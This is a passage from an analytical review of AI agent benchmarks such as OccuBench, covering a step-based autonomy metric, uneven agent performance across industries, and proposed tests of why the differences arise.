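SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps. If an agent completes 90% of two-step tasks, 82% of four-step tasks and 65% of six-step tasks, its autonomy is 4 when the required success rate, H, is 80%, and 6 when H is 60%. A user who needs 80% reliability should therefore give it four-step pieces of a longer job. The definition gives odd results if success doesn't fall steadily as the number of steps rises. An agent that completes 75% of three-step tasks and 81% of five-step tasks has an autonomy of 5 when H is 80%, even though it falls short of 80% on the three-step tasks.

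Agents' success in software engineering fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even though that field had many tasks. Agents had more autonomy in design. Across all fields, they were better at self-contained mental work and producing output than at finding information or coordinating with other people, and this difference was clearest on simpler tasks.

Outside computing, business and office work, the recordings included few tasks with more than six steps. High success rates in other fields may therefore mean only that the tests are short. Wang and colleagues found too little evidence about complex work in most occupations to judge agents' autonomy in them.

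The measure also counts only steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out how much the steps depend on each other and whether conditions change along the way. Both could matter a lot in transport. In OccuBench's delivery task, the two agents each made six calls, so counting steps would give them the same complexity score, but the difficulty lay in charging the battery before the trip.

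### Explaining the unevenness

Sun and colleagues suggest that models get far more training with tools in fields close to programming, because those are the fields with training environments. The Gym-Anything training experiment supports part of this explanation, since its models improved much more on programs they had trained on than on unfamiliar ones. The high scores in computational mathematics are also consistent with the explanation.

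The OccuBench results fit less well with the idea that agents do better in fields with public environments. Technology came third, behind business and public service, and few public environments exist for processing permits or evacuating prisons. However, OccuBench doesn't require agents to operate real software, which may be the skill that practice in a particular environment improves most. The filtering could also have removed technology's advantage by discarding tasks that the reference agent solved easily. A better test would be to train copies of one model in environments from different fields, then compare their improvement in each field on tasks not filtered by an agent's success.

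Hu and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the work itself. Business and public service tasks tend to follow documented procedures, they say, while transport requires balancing several constraints and education requires judgement about teaching. This is plausible for transport, given the number of routes, loads and schedules. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the scores, and don't show that the transport tasks have more constraints than the business ones.

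The reasoning-effort experiment could help test whether transport is hard because it requires planning. If so, GPT-5.2 should gain more from extra reasoning in transport than in business. Hu and colleagues presumably have the results for each industry, but they report only the gains for the whole benchmark.

Agents may also fail because they lack knowledge of the field, which Sun and colleagues consider the main bottleneck in their benchmark. In OccuBench, missing knowledge can't explain most of the tasks GPT-5.2 failed without reasoning. Turning reasoning on added no new information about pharmacies or ports, yet the model completed about 105 more tasks. It must already have had most of the knowledge those tasks required, or have been able to get it with the tools. Reasoning may have helped it recall and apply that knowledge.

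Most of the failures that Hu and colleagues describe in detail don't look like gaps in knowledge. In the hospital oxygen task, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 broke a permit rule that was stated in the instruction. The fish farm failure is closer to a gap in knowledge, because the instruction didn't mention the last water test.

Researchers could test directly whether a lack of knowledge explains agents' scores by giving them the reference documents from OccuBench's task-writing pipeline and seeing which industries improve. If education rose from 59% to 75% and transport stayed at 57%, that would suggest a lack of knowledge was holding agents back in education but not in transport. The documents might contain hints about the solutions, so a fair test would also need a control, such as a document of similar length from a neighbouring sub-topic.

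The benchmark may cause some of the differences between industries' scores. Simulator errors and questionable rubrics could lower an industry's average even if its work is no harder for agents. Hu and colleagues could check whether transport and education stay at the bottom under all three of their simulators. If the order of the industries changed with the simulator, the other explanations would account for little of the differences.

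Human results would help more than any of these checks. The agents' 57% on transport tasks would show a weakness if experienced dispatchers completed 95%, but if the dispatchers completed only 60%, the tasks would be hard or faulty. OccuBench has no human baseline. Having dispatchers, pharmacists and teachers attempt even ten tasks per industry would be far cheaper than building the environments that these fields lack.
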